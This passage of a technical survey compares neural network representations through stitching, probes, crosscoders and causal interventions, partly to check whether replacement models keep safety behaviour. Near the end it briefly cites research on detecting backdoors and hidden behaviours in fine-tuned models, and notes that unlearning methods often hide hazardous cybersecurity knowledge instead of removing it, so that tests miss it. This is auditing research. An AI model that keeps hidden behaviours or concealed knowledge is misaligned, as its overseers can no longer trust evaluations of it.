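Bansal and colleagues also argued that stitching is better than CKA for this purpose. Adding 1,000 columns of random numbers to a layer lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitch can give those columns zero weight. The stitching penalty is in units that people understand, such as percentage points of accuracy, whereas the practical difference between a CKA of 0.8 and one of 0.9 is unclear. Stitching can also show which network's layers are better. A weaker receiver's accuracy rose when it was given the early layers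 of a network with more training data, more training time or greater width. CKA is symmetric, so it could only show that the two layers were different.

The argument about useless columns depends on the task, as Bansal and colleagues acknowledge. A feature that signals a dangerous request is as useless as random numbers on a benchmark of harmless questions, so its absence will not affect a stitch trained on that benchmark. They reply that networks tend to learn similar representations for a variety of natural tasks.

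### What the penalty measures

Almudévar and Ortega worked out in three steps what a stitching penalty implies about information. They measure loss by cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that a model gives to the correct answer.

1. Choose which heads to allow, for example only those that form weighted sums.
2. Find the lowest loss that any allowed head reaches with a given layer, and subtract it from the lowest loss possible without seeing the input. The difference is the layer's usable information about the answer. With two equally common answers, guessing without the input gives a loss of 0.69. If the best allowed head brings this down to 0.20, the layer has 0.49 units of usable information.
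3. For stitching, allow only the receiver's head, applied either to its own layer or to the output of a stitch. The usable information that the receiver's layer adds to the sender's is then

max(0, loss of the best stitched network − loss of the receiver).

If the receiver's loss is 0.20 and the best stitched network's is 0.35, using the receiver's layer instead of the sender's lowers the loss by 0.15. Training a stitch on cross-entropy therefore estimates how much task information the sender lacks. The estimate applies to only one head, and a layer could contain information that this head can't use. The predictors being compared also use one layer or the other, never both.

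A penalty of zero doesn't show whether the receiver lacks information that the sender has. Within a single network, for example, an earlier layer can be stitched into the head of a later one if the stitch can do what the layers between them do, but the reverse may fail because those layers have discarded information. Almudévar and Ortega therefore require stitches in both directions. They divide each stitched network's accuracy by its receiver's and keep the lower ratio, so a pair with ratios of 0.99 and 0.70 scores 0.70. Among their image classifiers, the two directions most often gave nearly the same result, but large differences were also common. Someone testing a replacement model should stitch the candidate's early layers into the reference model's head and the reference's early layers into the candidate's.

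### Fine-grained and coarse tasks

In the same framework, a coarse benchmark is weak evidence that two representations match. Almudévar and Ortega proved that two layers with the same information about a fine-grained task also have the same information about any coarser task whose answers follow from the fine-grained ones. For example, two layers that match on the breed of a dog or cat also match on whether it is a dog or a cat, because the breed determines the species.

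Two networks' layers can stitch perfectly in both directions even when each holds information that the other has lost. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of beagles, poodles, tabbies and Siamese cats. Network P's layer separates the two dog breeds but represents all cats alike, while network Q's layer separates the two cat breeds but represents all dogs alike. Both networks can still score 100% on the question "dog or cat?", and their layers can stitch perfectly in both directions.

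In this example, the two networks score equally even on a finer benchmark. When the task is to identify the breed, each network is correct for one species and guesses for the other, so both score 75%. Equal accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of matching representations than equal information about the same task, and it is weaker still when the task is coarse.

Almudévar and Ortega tested the result on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs with 100 classes grouped into 20 broader ones. They kept networks trained on the 100 classes, gave them new heads for the 20, and repeated the stitching. Similarity on the 20 classes was at least as high as on the 100, with rare exceptions among very similar pairs. Almudévar and Ortega attribute these exceptions to noise in training the stitches.

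Many benchmarks for language models are coarse in this sense. Whether a response is a refusal follows from the full response, so two layers with the same information about full responses also match on refusals. But two layers that match only on refusals may differ in everything else that determines what the models write. The theorem covers only tasks that follow from the fine-grained one, so two layers that match on dog and cat breeds may not both contain information about whether the animal is injured.

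### Colour stitched into shape

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found an early sign that stitching could mislead. In *Model Stitching*, they joined every ordered pair of 16 small image networks at all combinations of layers. A late layer of the sending network could be stitched with high accuracy into almost any earlier point of the receiving network, although they had expected each layer to fit only a few layers at a similar depth. They suspected that the stitches produced unusual activations that happened to yield the right class, but their test of this was inconclusive.

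In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) then built networks that they knew relied on different information. They started from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and gave each digit class its own background colour, so that both colour and shape identified the class. They trained a receiver on digits with random background colours, which forced it to use shape. They trained one sender on images in which only colour predicted the label, and another on plain patches of colour with no digit.

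They trained and tested the stitches on images where colour and shape agreed. The intact receiver scored 97.8% on these images. With a stitch before the first block of layers, accuracy rose to 99.9% for both colour senders, and it also exceeded 97.8% at every other depth tested. By the usual criterion, a network that classifies by colour was fully compatible with one that classifies by shape.

The senders might have passed on shape information that they didn't use themselves. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues took a receiver trained on grey digits, then trained and tested the stitch only on patches of plain colour. The patches contained no digits, so there was no shape information to pass on. The receiver's accuracy on real digits was 99.0%, and the stitched network classified the patches with 100% accuracy at every layer.

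Next they replaced the sender with artificial representations. They drew ten random vectors, one for each class, and added noise to make 6,000 representations around each. These also stitched successfully into the digit receiver.

They tried the same idea with larger networks. One had learned to classify ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Another had learned from Stylized ImageNet, which scrambles local texture so that networks must rely on shape. A third recognised ten bird species from recordings of their songs turned into images. The table gives the percentage of items the stitched networks classified correctly.

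| Sender and receiver | Before block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final layer | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| Ten ImageNet classes into birdsong | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

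The two accuracies in the birdsong row come from different tasks. Smith and colleagues paired each of ten ImageNet classes with a bird species, and the stitched network classified photographs as the correct species 88.4% of the time. The 78.0% is the accuracy of the receiver, the birdsong network, on actual songs. Without a trained stitch, that network scored 6.6% on the photographs, about what guessing would give. Smith and colleagues chose 78.0% as the stricter baseline. They ran each of these larger experiments once, and rest their main claims on the controlled experiments with digits.

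These results also undermine using stitching to decide which representation is better. The sender trained on plain colour raised the digit network's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, which suggests that the plain-colour representation is better. But the digit network raised the plain-colour network's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%, which by the same reasoning suggests the opposite. Stitching the digit network to itself also raised its accuracy, to 99.5%, so the stitch itself adds some ability.

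The extra trainable layer could itself account for that gain. To check this, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, inserted the same kind of stitch into each original model and compared the combined network with these self-stitched versions. Their combinations of large vision models still performed better, so in that case the sender contributed something that the extra layer could not.

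### Why well-separated clusters stitch

Smith and colleagues explain this by the way a good classifier gathers the representations of each class into a cluster and keeps the clusters apart. If a layer has at least nine dimensions and ten compact clusters in general position, an affine map can move each cluster's centre to any chosen point. The stitch can therefore put the red patches where the receiver's head labels inputs as sevens, and the green ones where it labels them as threes, regardless of what made the sender group the inputs.

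Smith and colleagues tested this by cutting a digit network and rejoining it with a stitch trained on shifted labels, so that a 0 counted as a 1 and a 1 as a 2. At the later layers, the stitched network learned to classify a 0 as a 1, even though a network must represent the two differently to tell them apart. In a separate test, they spread the clusters of random noise more widely, which made them harder to separate. The stitched network scored 99.7% with a radius of 0.5 and 96.0% with a radius of 1.0, the latter below the receiver's own 98%.

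The findings are compatible with Almudévar and Ortega's theory. On images where colour and shape agree, each of them determines the label, so a colour layer and a shape layer can hold the same information about the label even though they hold different information about the image. Stitching tests whether the layers match in what they hold about the label, and it is a mistake to take it as evidence that they match in what they hold about the image. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) likewise treats finding related representations and validating a combined model as separate tasks.

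Successful stitches between models have served as evidence that networks converge on a shared representation of reality. The colour results weaken this argument. So does the success of stitching with random noise and ImageNet, since the two have no obvious shared reality to represent.

Using an untrained sender as a control can reveal some of these cases. Plain colours stay well separated after passing through random layers, and when Smith and colleagues stitched an untrained sender into the grey-digit receiver, the combined network reached 100% accuracy on colour patches. When an untrained sender does as well as the trained one, the trained sender's success is not evidence about what it learned.

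### Why a failed stitch proves little

Some stitches failed. Those from the network trained on Stylized ImageNet never came close to the accuracy of the ordinary ImageNet receiver, perhaps because the Stylized ImageNet network was a weaker classifier and its clusters overlapped more. Random noise failed at the two earliest points of the ImageNet network. In VGG19, a different type of digit network, one noise stitch's accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% depending on the stitch's random starting weights.

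A successful stitch proves that a suitable map exists, but a failed one may only mean that training didn't find it. The formula above requires the loss of the best possible stitched network, while the analyst has only the loss of the one that training produced. Apart from sampling error, the measured penalty is therefore an upper limit on the true penalty.

Mai and colleagues, for example, joined two large vision models, DINOv2 as the sender and SigLIP2 as the receiver, after the second of 24 layers. When they trained the stitch directly on the labels of a satellite-image task, accuracy was 25.1%. When they first trained it to reproduce the receiver's final activations and then switched to the labels, accuracy rose to 51.7%. Simple classifiers on the two intact models scored 46.7% and 53.5%. The models, layer and type of stitch were the same in both cases, so the training method caused the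 low score. Mai and colleagues suggest that the training signal weakens as it passes back through 22 frozen layers. When they joined the models after layer 22 instead, the two methods differed by only 3.2 points.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, still regard a failure under task-loss matching as good evidence that two layers are functionally different. Given what Mai and colleagues found, that conclusion seems safe only after stitching has failed with several training methods and starting points, and after a layer has been successfully stitched to itself.

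### Matching the activations directly

Balogh and Jelasity focused mainly on the misleading success. They tested whether task-loss matching would rate each layer of a network as most similar to itself, as any sensible measure should. They also repeated Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test between separately trained networks. They used ten convolutional networks (ResNet-18) and ten small vision transformers.

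| Measure | Finds the same layer: ResNet, transformer | Finds the corresponding layer: ResNet, transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.8%, 24.2% | 35.3%, 10.0% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100%, 100% | 66.4%, 11.9% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100%, 100% | 92.5%, 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100%, 100% | 96.1%, 34.8% |

Random guessing would find the right layer about 12% of the time in the ResNets and 8% in the transformers. Task-loss matching failed to identify a transformer layer as most similar to itself three times out of four.

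To find the cause, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognise activations unlike those a layer normally produces. The detectors could usually tell the stitched activations from the receiver's own almost perfectly, even when the stitched network was highly accurate. This supports Hernandez and colleagues' suspicion. Training on labels rewards any activation that produces the right answer, including ones the receiver would never produce on its own.

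Direct matching trains the stitch without labels. It minimizes the distance between the converted representation and the receiver's own representation of the same input:

minimize the average of ‖s(sender's representation) − receiver's representation‖

For an affine stitch, direct matching takes a single standard least-squares calculation. The analyst then runs the receiver's head and measures accuracy as before. When direct matching gave high accuracy, the activations were usually normal for the receiver.

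Balogh and Jelasity also applied Ding and colleagues' tests of sensitivity and specificity. Across two architectures and three datasets, direct matching scored by accuracy had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 for sensitivity and 0.89 to 0.98 for specificity. No other measure in the comparison was as consistent. Correlations were as low as 0.63 for CKA on sensitivity and 0.42 for PWCCA on specificity, and Procrustes distance showed no significant relationship in one setting. All the networks were image classifiers.

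Direct matching can be too strict, because it counts errors in directions that the head ignores. Csiszárik and colleagues found that direct matching ruined accuracy at several layers where task-loss matching worked well. Mai and colleagues found that a tiny mismatch at an early layer could grow into a large one by the final layer.

Stitching can also be too lenient if the analyst looks only at accuracy. Network A represents (0, 0) and (1, 1) identically, while B represents them as (0, 0) and (2, 1). The closest affine stitch sends both to the midpoint, (1, ½), and B's head turns this into 1 − 2 × ½ = 0, the correct answer for both. The stitched network is right on all four items, although the stitch explains only 9% of the variance in B's layer. Analysts should therefore report the matching error along with the accuracy.

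### Testing what the sender ignores

Direct matching prevents abnormal activations, but it doesn't reliably distinguish a network that relies on colour from one that relies on shape. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) trained a sender on CIFAR-10 photographs with an added coloured pixel that indicated the class. The sender relied on the pixel so heavily that it did barely better than chance on ordinary photographs. It still stitched well into an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at the deep layers, whether they trained the stitch on labels, on the receiver's outputs or by direct matching.

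They propose two changes. Functional latent alignment is a compromise between training on the output and matching a single layer. It trains the stitch so that every later layer of the receiver, up to the last one before the output, behaves as it does in the intact network. For each of these layers, the error is

‖activations in the stitched network − activations in the intact receiver‖ / ‖activations in the intact receiver‖

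and training minimizes the average. Dividing by the size of the activations stops layers with large values from dominating. This guards against stitches that get the right output by an abnormal route, and it is less strict than direct matching about differences that later layers remove. By itself, it was fooled by the coloured pixel too.

The second change, invariance-aware stitching, deals with the pixel. It tests whether the receiver also ignores the differences that the sender ignores:

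1. For each training image, start from random noise and adjust it in 200 small steps until the sender represents it almost exactly as it represents the image.
2. Train the stitch on these synthetic images, using the intact receiver's response to each one as the target.
3. Test the stitched network on ordinary images.

If the receiver also treats the synthetic image and the original alike, substituting one for the other changes nothing. Otherwise, the stitch learns the wrong targets, and the stitched network disagrees with the receiver on ordinary images. Training on the original labels wouldn't reveal this difference, because the substitution would change neither the sender's representation nor the label.

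In the XOR example, A represents (½, ½) exactly as it represents (0, 0) and (1, 1), so (½, ½) can replace both in training. B outputs 1 at (½, ½), so the stitch from A learns to produce 1 for all three inputs. On the real benchmark, the stitched network then outputs 1 for every item and agrees with B on only two of the four. Ordinary stitching gave full agreement, so this method detects a difference between A and B that no benchmark item reveals.

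Athanasiadis and colleagues compared the stitched network's probabilities with the receiver's on each image, scaled so that an exact duplicate scores 100%. Under invariance-aware stitching, agreement between the pixel-reading sender and the ordinary receiver fell to chance. Agreement fell least for a sender that differed only in its random starting weights, and more for one trained by a different method, as one would expect.

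They also checked whether a stitch could exploit a clue that neither network had used. They joined a sender trained on ten ImageNet classes to the CIFAR-10 receiver and trained the stitch on photographs containing pixels that revealed the class. They measured how much agreement with the receiver fell when they swapped these pixels between classes in the test photographs. Stitches trained with every ordinary method relied on the pixels to some extent. With invariance-aware training on the receiver's responses, the drop in agreement was much smaller and often close to zero.

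Ordinary stitching had suggested that robust networks, which train on images altered slightly to cause mistakes, were functionally similar to standard networks on unaltered images. Invariance-aware stitching revealed clear differences between the two types, and showed that robust networks were more similar to each other than networks in any other pairing.

No version of the method was best in every case. Training on the receiver's final outputs tended to give the highest agreement in transformers but gave the stitch more freedom to exploit new clues. In one larger transformer, this training failed to stitch a network to itself properly. Athanasiadis and colleagues point out that nobody has an independent measure of true functional similarity to check the scores against.

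The synthetic images begin as noise and need not resemble the inputs a replacement model will receive, so a low score may reflect differences that never matter in use. The experiments covered only image classifiers. Words can't be adjusted in small steps as pixels can, so language models would need another way to produce inputs that the sender represents identically. *NinaXander* (2026) joins frozen language models of different families and measures separately how well their representations agree and how much of one can be recovered from the other.

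## Comparing features and the use made of them

A stitched network can give the right answers even when the sender relies on colour and the receiver on shape. An analyst can find such a difference directly by looking for one feature at a time in each model and then checking how the model uses it. Both steps are necessary because a layer can encode a feature that the head ignores.

### Probes for a named feature

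If the analyst can name the feature, the simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts the feature from a layer's activations:

1. Collect inputs, about half of which have the feature, and label them.
2. Run both models on the inputs and record one layer's activations in each.
3. Train a probe for each model. A linear probe computes w·a + b from the activation vector a and predicts "present" when the result is positive.
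4. Compare the two probes' accuracy on new inputs.

Independently trained models need separate probes because their units don't correspond. For a compressed copy, the analyst can also reuse the reference model's probe unchanged to test whether the feature still lies in the same direction.

The hand-made XOR networks differ on this test. A probe for "x₁ exceeds x₂" scores 100% on network A, whose first unit is positive only when x₁ exceeds x₂. Network B gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same representation, so any probe gets one of them wrong and scores at most 75%, no better than a probe that always outputs "absent".

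A successful probe shows that a feature is present, but *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) notes that a probe can succeed on a representation that plays no causal role in the network's behaviour. Suppose two networks share a layer that again combines the four units of A and B, and one network has A's head while the other has B's. The probe scores 100% on both. But for the input (1, 0), setting A's first unit to zero changes the output of the network with A's head from 1 to 0 and leaves the other network's output at 1.

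In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to dangerous requests. At the last position before a model starts its response, they list the 100 tokens that each layer makes most available for later output, and count those about refusal, risk or illegality. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt produces more such tokens than a randomly chosen harmless prompt with alarming wording. The score measures recognition of danger, and they warn that a model can keep this recognition and still write a harmful answer.

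### Learning a shared dictionary

Probes find only features that someone has thought to name. Model diffing looks for features that one model has and the other lacks, without a list of candidates. Most versions build on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

The dictionary can have many more entries than the layer has units. One reason is superposition, the idea that a layer can encode more features than it has units if few features are active at once. Single units would then respond to mixtures of features. Anthropic (2023) cited such mixtures as the reason not to treat neurons as the basic components of a network. Its example was a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

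A sparse autoencoder works in three steps:

1. The encoder turns the activation vector a into one non-negative number per entry, f = ReLU(Wa + c).
2. The decoder adds up the entries' directions dⱼ, each multiplied by its number, to get the reconstruction â = Σ fⱼdⱼ + b.
3. Training minimizes ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fⱼ, with the directions dⱼ held at a fixed length.

The first term in step 3 is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the entries fⱼ to zero for each input. The analyst then interprets an entry by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

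Two autoencoders trained separately would give two unrelated dictionaries. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for both models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe a version for comparing a base model with a chat model fine-tuned from it:

1. Run both models on the same text and record the activations a_base and a_chat.
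2. A single encoder reads both vectors and produces one set of numbers fⱼ, which the two models share.
3. Each entry has two directions, and the decoder uses dⱼ_base to reconstruct a_base and dⱼ_chat to reconstruct a_chat.
4. Training minimizes the two reconstruction errors plus λ Σ fⱼ(‖dⱼ_base‖ + ‖dⱼ_chat‖).

An entry that helps to reconstruct only one model has no use for a direction in the other, so training should shrink that direction to zero. The usual rule for assigning entries therefore compares the two lengths:

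Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

Minder and colleagues call an entry chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. An entry whose chat direction is twice as long as its base direction has Δ = 0.75, so it falls into none of these groups.

If the two models have corresponding units, a simpler option is a sparse autoencoder that takes only the difference between their activations as input. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares this method with crosscoders on a fine-tuned model and its base model. The paper's crosscoder has 30,720 entries for layers of 960 units.

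### Shared features that look exclusive

Minder and colleagues showed that the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to the chat model, in two ways.

First, shrinkage can make a shared feature count as chat-only. Suppose a feature adds 1.0 to the chat model's activations along some direction but only 0.4 to the base model's, and take f = 1 and λ = 1. For the chat model, training finds the length u that minimizes (1.0 − u)² + u, which is 0.5. For the base model, it minimizes (0.4 − u)² + u, which gives u = 0. The entry then has Δ = 1 and counts as chat-only, although the base model has the feature at 40% of the chat model's strength.

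The second is duplication. The penalty on a shared entry is λf(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖). A chat-only entry and a base-only entry for the same feature have the same total penalty, so the penalty does not favor the shared entry. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose directions were identical.

Their test for false exclusives, latent scaling, takes an entry's chat direction and finds the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's activations, by minimizing

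Σ ‖βf(x)d_chat − a_base(x)‖²

over many texts x. They do the same for the chat model and divide the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example the ratio is 0.4. Applying the same calculation separately to the reconstruction and to the reconstruction error distinguishes the two causes, since shrinkage leaves the feature in the error and duplication leaves it in the reconstruction.

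BatchTopK addresses this problem by enforcing sparsity without a penalty. It keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of texts, an average of k per text. No penalty then pushes useful directions to zero, and a duplicated feature uses two of the limited activations where a shared entry would use one.

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Google's 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 models. The version with the penalty found 3,176 chat-only entries, but most failed the scaling test. Most of the chat-only entries from the BatchTopK version passed. Some of these were specific enough to matter for a comparison of safety behaviour. One refusal entry fired on a prejudiced remark about French people but not on a question about building a bomb, for which the model had other entries.

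They also checked whether the entries affect behaviour. They added the chat-only entries' contributions to the base model's activations, fed the result into the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the intact chat model's output. Over the first few tokens of a response, the half of the BatchTopK entries with the highest Δ reduced the divergence by 50%, and the half with the lowest Δ reduced it by 6%. In the version with the penalty, Δ did not distinguish the entries that mattered from the rest.

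About 40% of the chat-only entries fired mainly on the special markers that separate the user's message from the reply. A comparison on ordinary web text, which lacks these markers, would probably miss many of those entries.

### Crosscoders for models of different designs

The reverse error, missing a real difference, also occurs because training favours shared entries, which lower both models' reconstruction error, over entries that lower only one model's. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, dealt with this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model, so that each model's reconstruction can use only the shared entries and its own. An entry reserved for model A has no direction in model B, so training can't turn it into a shared entry to lower B's reconstruction error.

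Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested reserved dictionary entries on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. A crosscoder with reserved entries recovered more of these exclusive concepts than a standard one, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, but it usually produced more false positives. The researchers accept the extra false positives in safety audits because later checks can remove them but can't recover a missed feature.

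They then compared two pairs of language models with different architectures, reserving 5% of the dictionary for each model. They trained on 100 million matched pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. Because the models split text into different tokens, the researchers first had to align the token positions.

| Model | Exclusive features found |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (compared with Llama) | alignment with the Chinese Communist Party; separate entries for official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and "debt trap" diplomacy |
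| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (compared with Qwen) | American exceptionalism |
| GPT-OSS-20B (compared with DeepSeek) | identity as ChatGPT; refusal to reproduce copyrighted material |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (compared with GPT-OSS) | alignment with the Chinese Communist Party |

The researchers expected the political features because of earlier work, but they had not known about the copyright mechanism. A standard crosscoder trained on Llama and Qwen found only a less exclusive version of the Communist Party feature and none of the other features in that pair of models.

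The main check was steering, or adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text. Steering Qwen towards the Communist Party feature produced propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and steering it away produced a more truthful answer where the unsteered model had refused. Across 30 prompts, an AI judge found that steering with the two main political features had strong effects in the models that had them and almost none in the other model of the pair.

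In a second check that didn't depend on the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, as in stitching by direct matching, to translate each entry's direction. They steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translation. The AI judge rated the similarity of the resulting texts from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus that rating. All the main features got the maximum exclusivity score of 5.

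Even so, most of the entries reserved for one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only for generating candidate differences to check. The results also varied across three training runs with different random starts. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all three, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two.

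"Exclusive" here refers to a direction in the activations. Llama may well represent the concept of alignment with the Communist Party, but the crosscoder found no direction in Llama that corresponds to Qwen's and has the same effect.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Finding no difference is weak evidence that two models match, because a dictionary never reconstructs the activations completely. The crosscoders of Jiralerspong and Bricken explained about 82% of the variance. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reached about 87% when comparing a standard model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. The paper concludes that crosscoders need considerable changes to compare such different designs well.

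The part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct can affect behaviour. When Minder and colleagues replaced the base model's reconstruction error with the chat model's, the output, measured over whole responses, came slightly closer to the chat model's than when they replaced the reconstructed part.

Rare and weak features are the most likely to be missing from the crosscoder. Training minimizes squared error, so, like CKA, it gives most weight to directions with high variance. Leaving out a feature present on one input in a thousand adds about 1/250 as much error as leaving out an equally strong feature present on half of them. Omitting a feature that never occurs in the training text adds no error.

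A crosscoder gives each entry the same activation fⱼ in both models, so it also can't represent a single feature that has different triggers in each model. For example, fine-tuning might leave a refusal feature's direction unchanged but make it respond to fewer requests. Minder and colleagues describe it as a significant limitation that crosscoders can't distinguish a new feature from an old one with a changed activation pattern. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, which is meant to change only a small part of a model's behaviour.

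### Swapping a feature and checking the outputs

Even if two models share a feature, their heads may use it differently. To test this directly, an analyst can take an entry that a crosscoder assigns to both models, subtract its contribution fⱼdⱼ from each model's activations, run both heads, and compare how the output probabilities change.

Removing a feature tests only one change. An interchange intervention replaces the feature's value with the value it has for another input:

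1. Choose a target input and a source input that differ in the feature.
2. Run the network on the source and record the activations that encode the feature.
3. Run the network on the target, but insert the recorded activations.
4. Check whether the output changes as it should if only that feature had changed.

Suppose the target in network A is (0, 0) and we replace the first unit's activation with its value for the source (1, 0). The head then adds 1 and 0 and outputs 1, as the rule "x₁ exceeds x₂, or x₂ exceeds x₁" predicts. If the source is (0, 1) instead, the unit's activation is 0 and the output stays at 0. Replacing any part of network B's layer in the same way can't reproduce this difference, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same representation there.

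In larger networks a feature may be spread over many units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) proposed distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation Q that gathers the feature into a few coordinates, swaps those coordinates, and rotates back:

new activation = Q⁻¹((I − D)Qh_target + DQh_source)

Here h is an activation vector, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with ones at the coordinates to be swapped and zeros elsewhere. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer a proposed algorithm predicts.

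In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) extended this to two networks by learning one rotation for each, so that the source activations can come from the other model. In one of his tasks, a network sees between 1 and 20 items and must produce the same number of responses. If one model has seen two items and receives the count from another that has seen five, it should produce five responses. The method requires swaps to work in both directions between the models, and also within each model. Grant points out that ordinary stitching works in only one direction and can use activity in the sender that doesn't affect the sender's own behaviour.

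In his experiments with small networks, recurrent models encoded numbers differently depending on the task they had learned. He also applied the method to copies of a 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model fine-tuned to be toxic or non-toxic, and it revealed their misalignment.

### Why the map must be limited

The rotation in these tests is a choice, and a more flexible map would make them meaningless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, almost any network can match almost any algorithm for the same task perfectly. The theorem has five assumptions:

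- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every input has its own distinct representation at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector produces each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to follow the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input has its own representation, a flexible map can act as a lookup table. It identifies the input, works out the value the algorithm's variable would have, and stores this value in the coordinates to be swapped. After the swap, the inverse map only has to return some vector for which the remaining layers give the required answer, so the map contains the algorithm even if the network does not.

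The proof guarantees only that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues used language models from the Pythia family to test whether training can find one that also works on new inputs. The models had to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm first determines which of the two people is giving and then outputs the other person's name.

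With a flexible map, even untrained models matched the algorithm perfectly on held-out swaps. Trained models too small to learn the task also matched it, but less closely. With a linear map, the largest model (410 million weights) came close to a perfect match only when fully trained, and the match improved roughly in step with its accuracy.

Flexible maps also erased differences between layers. A small network judged whether two pairs of vectors both contained equal vectors or both contained unequal ones. Linear maps matched two algorithms to this network much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, while flexible maps matched both almost perfectly at every layer. The flexible maps' match with another algorithm stayed at about 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

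Comparing two models directly carries the same danger, because a flexible map could compute the reference model's refusal mechanism itself and make the candidate appear to contain it. The analyst should choose the type of map in advance, test the map on new inputs and, as with stitching, use an untrained network as a control.

Limiting the map to rotations can also mislead, because some features may not lie along straight directions, and a linear test will then show a difference that doesn't exist. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex the map should be, and note that the earlier debate about the complexity of probes was never settled either. Even with a limited map, a match may not be unique. They cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which found that many different algorithms can match the same network.

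### Comparing neuron by neuron

Dictionaries and rotations would matter less if single neurons had clear meanings, and several studies in 2026 suggest that many do. These neurons are the units in the middle of a transformer's feed-forward blocks. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that a model's computations are as sparse in these neurons as in the entries of a sparse autoencoder.

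In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the analyst considers.

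A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this on another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each token increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, an AI judge could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also found that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

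In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One Llama neuron fires on text about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the Gospels. In both, it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist.

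The claim remains disputed. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood.

If the claim holds, it is most useful for comparing a model with its compressed or fine-tuned versions, whose neurons keep their original positions. An analyst could compare each neuron with its counterpart and describe what changed, without training a dictionary that might shrink or duplicate features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this with fine-tuned models that had hidden behaviours, and the comparison helped an auditor find those behaviours. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity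 knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a low score on a test of that knowledge did not show that it was gone.

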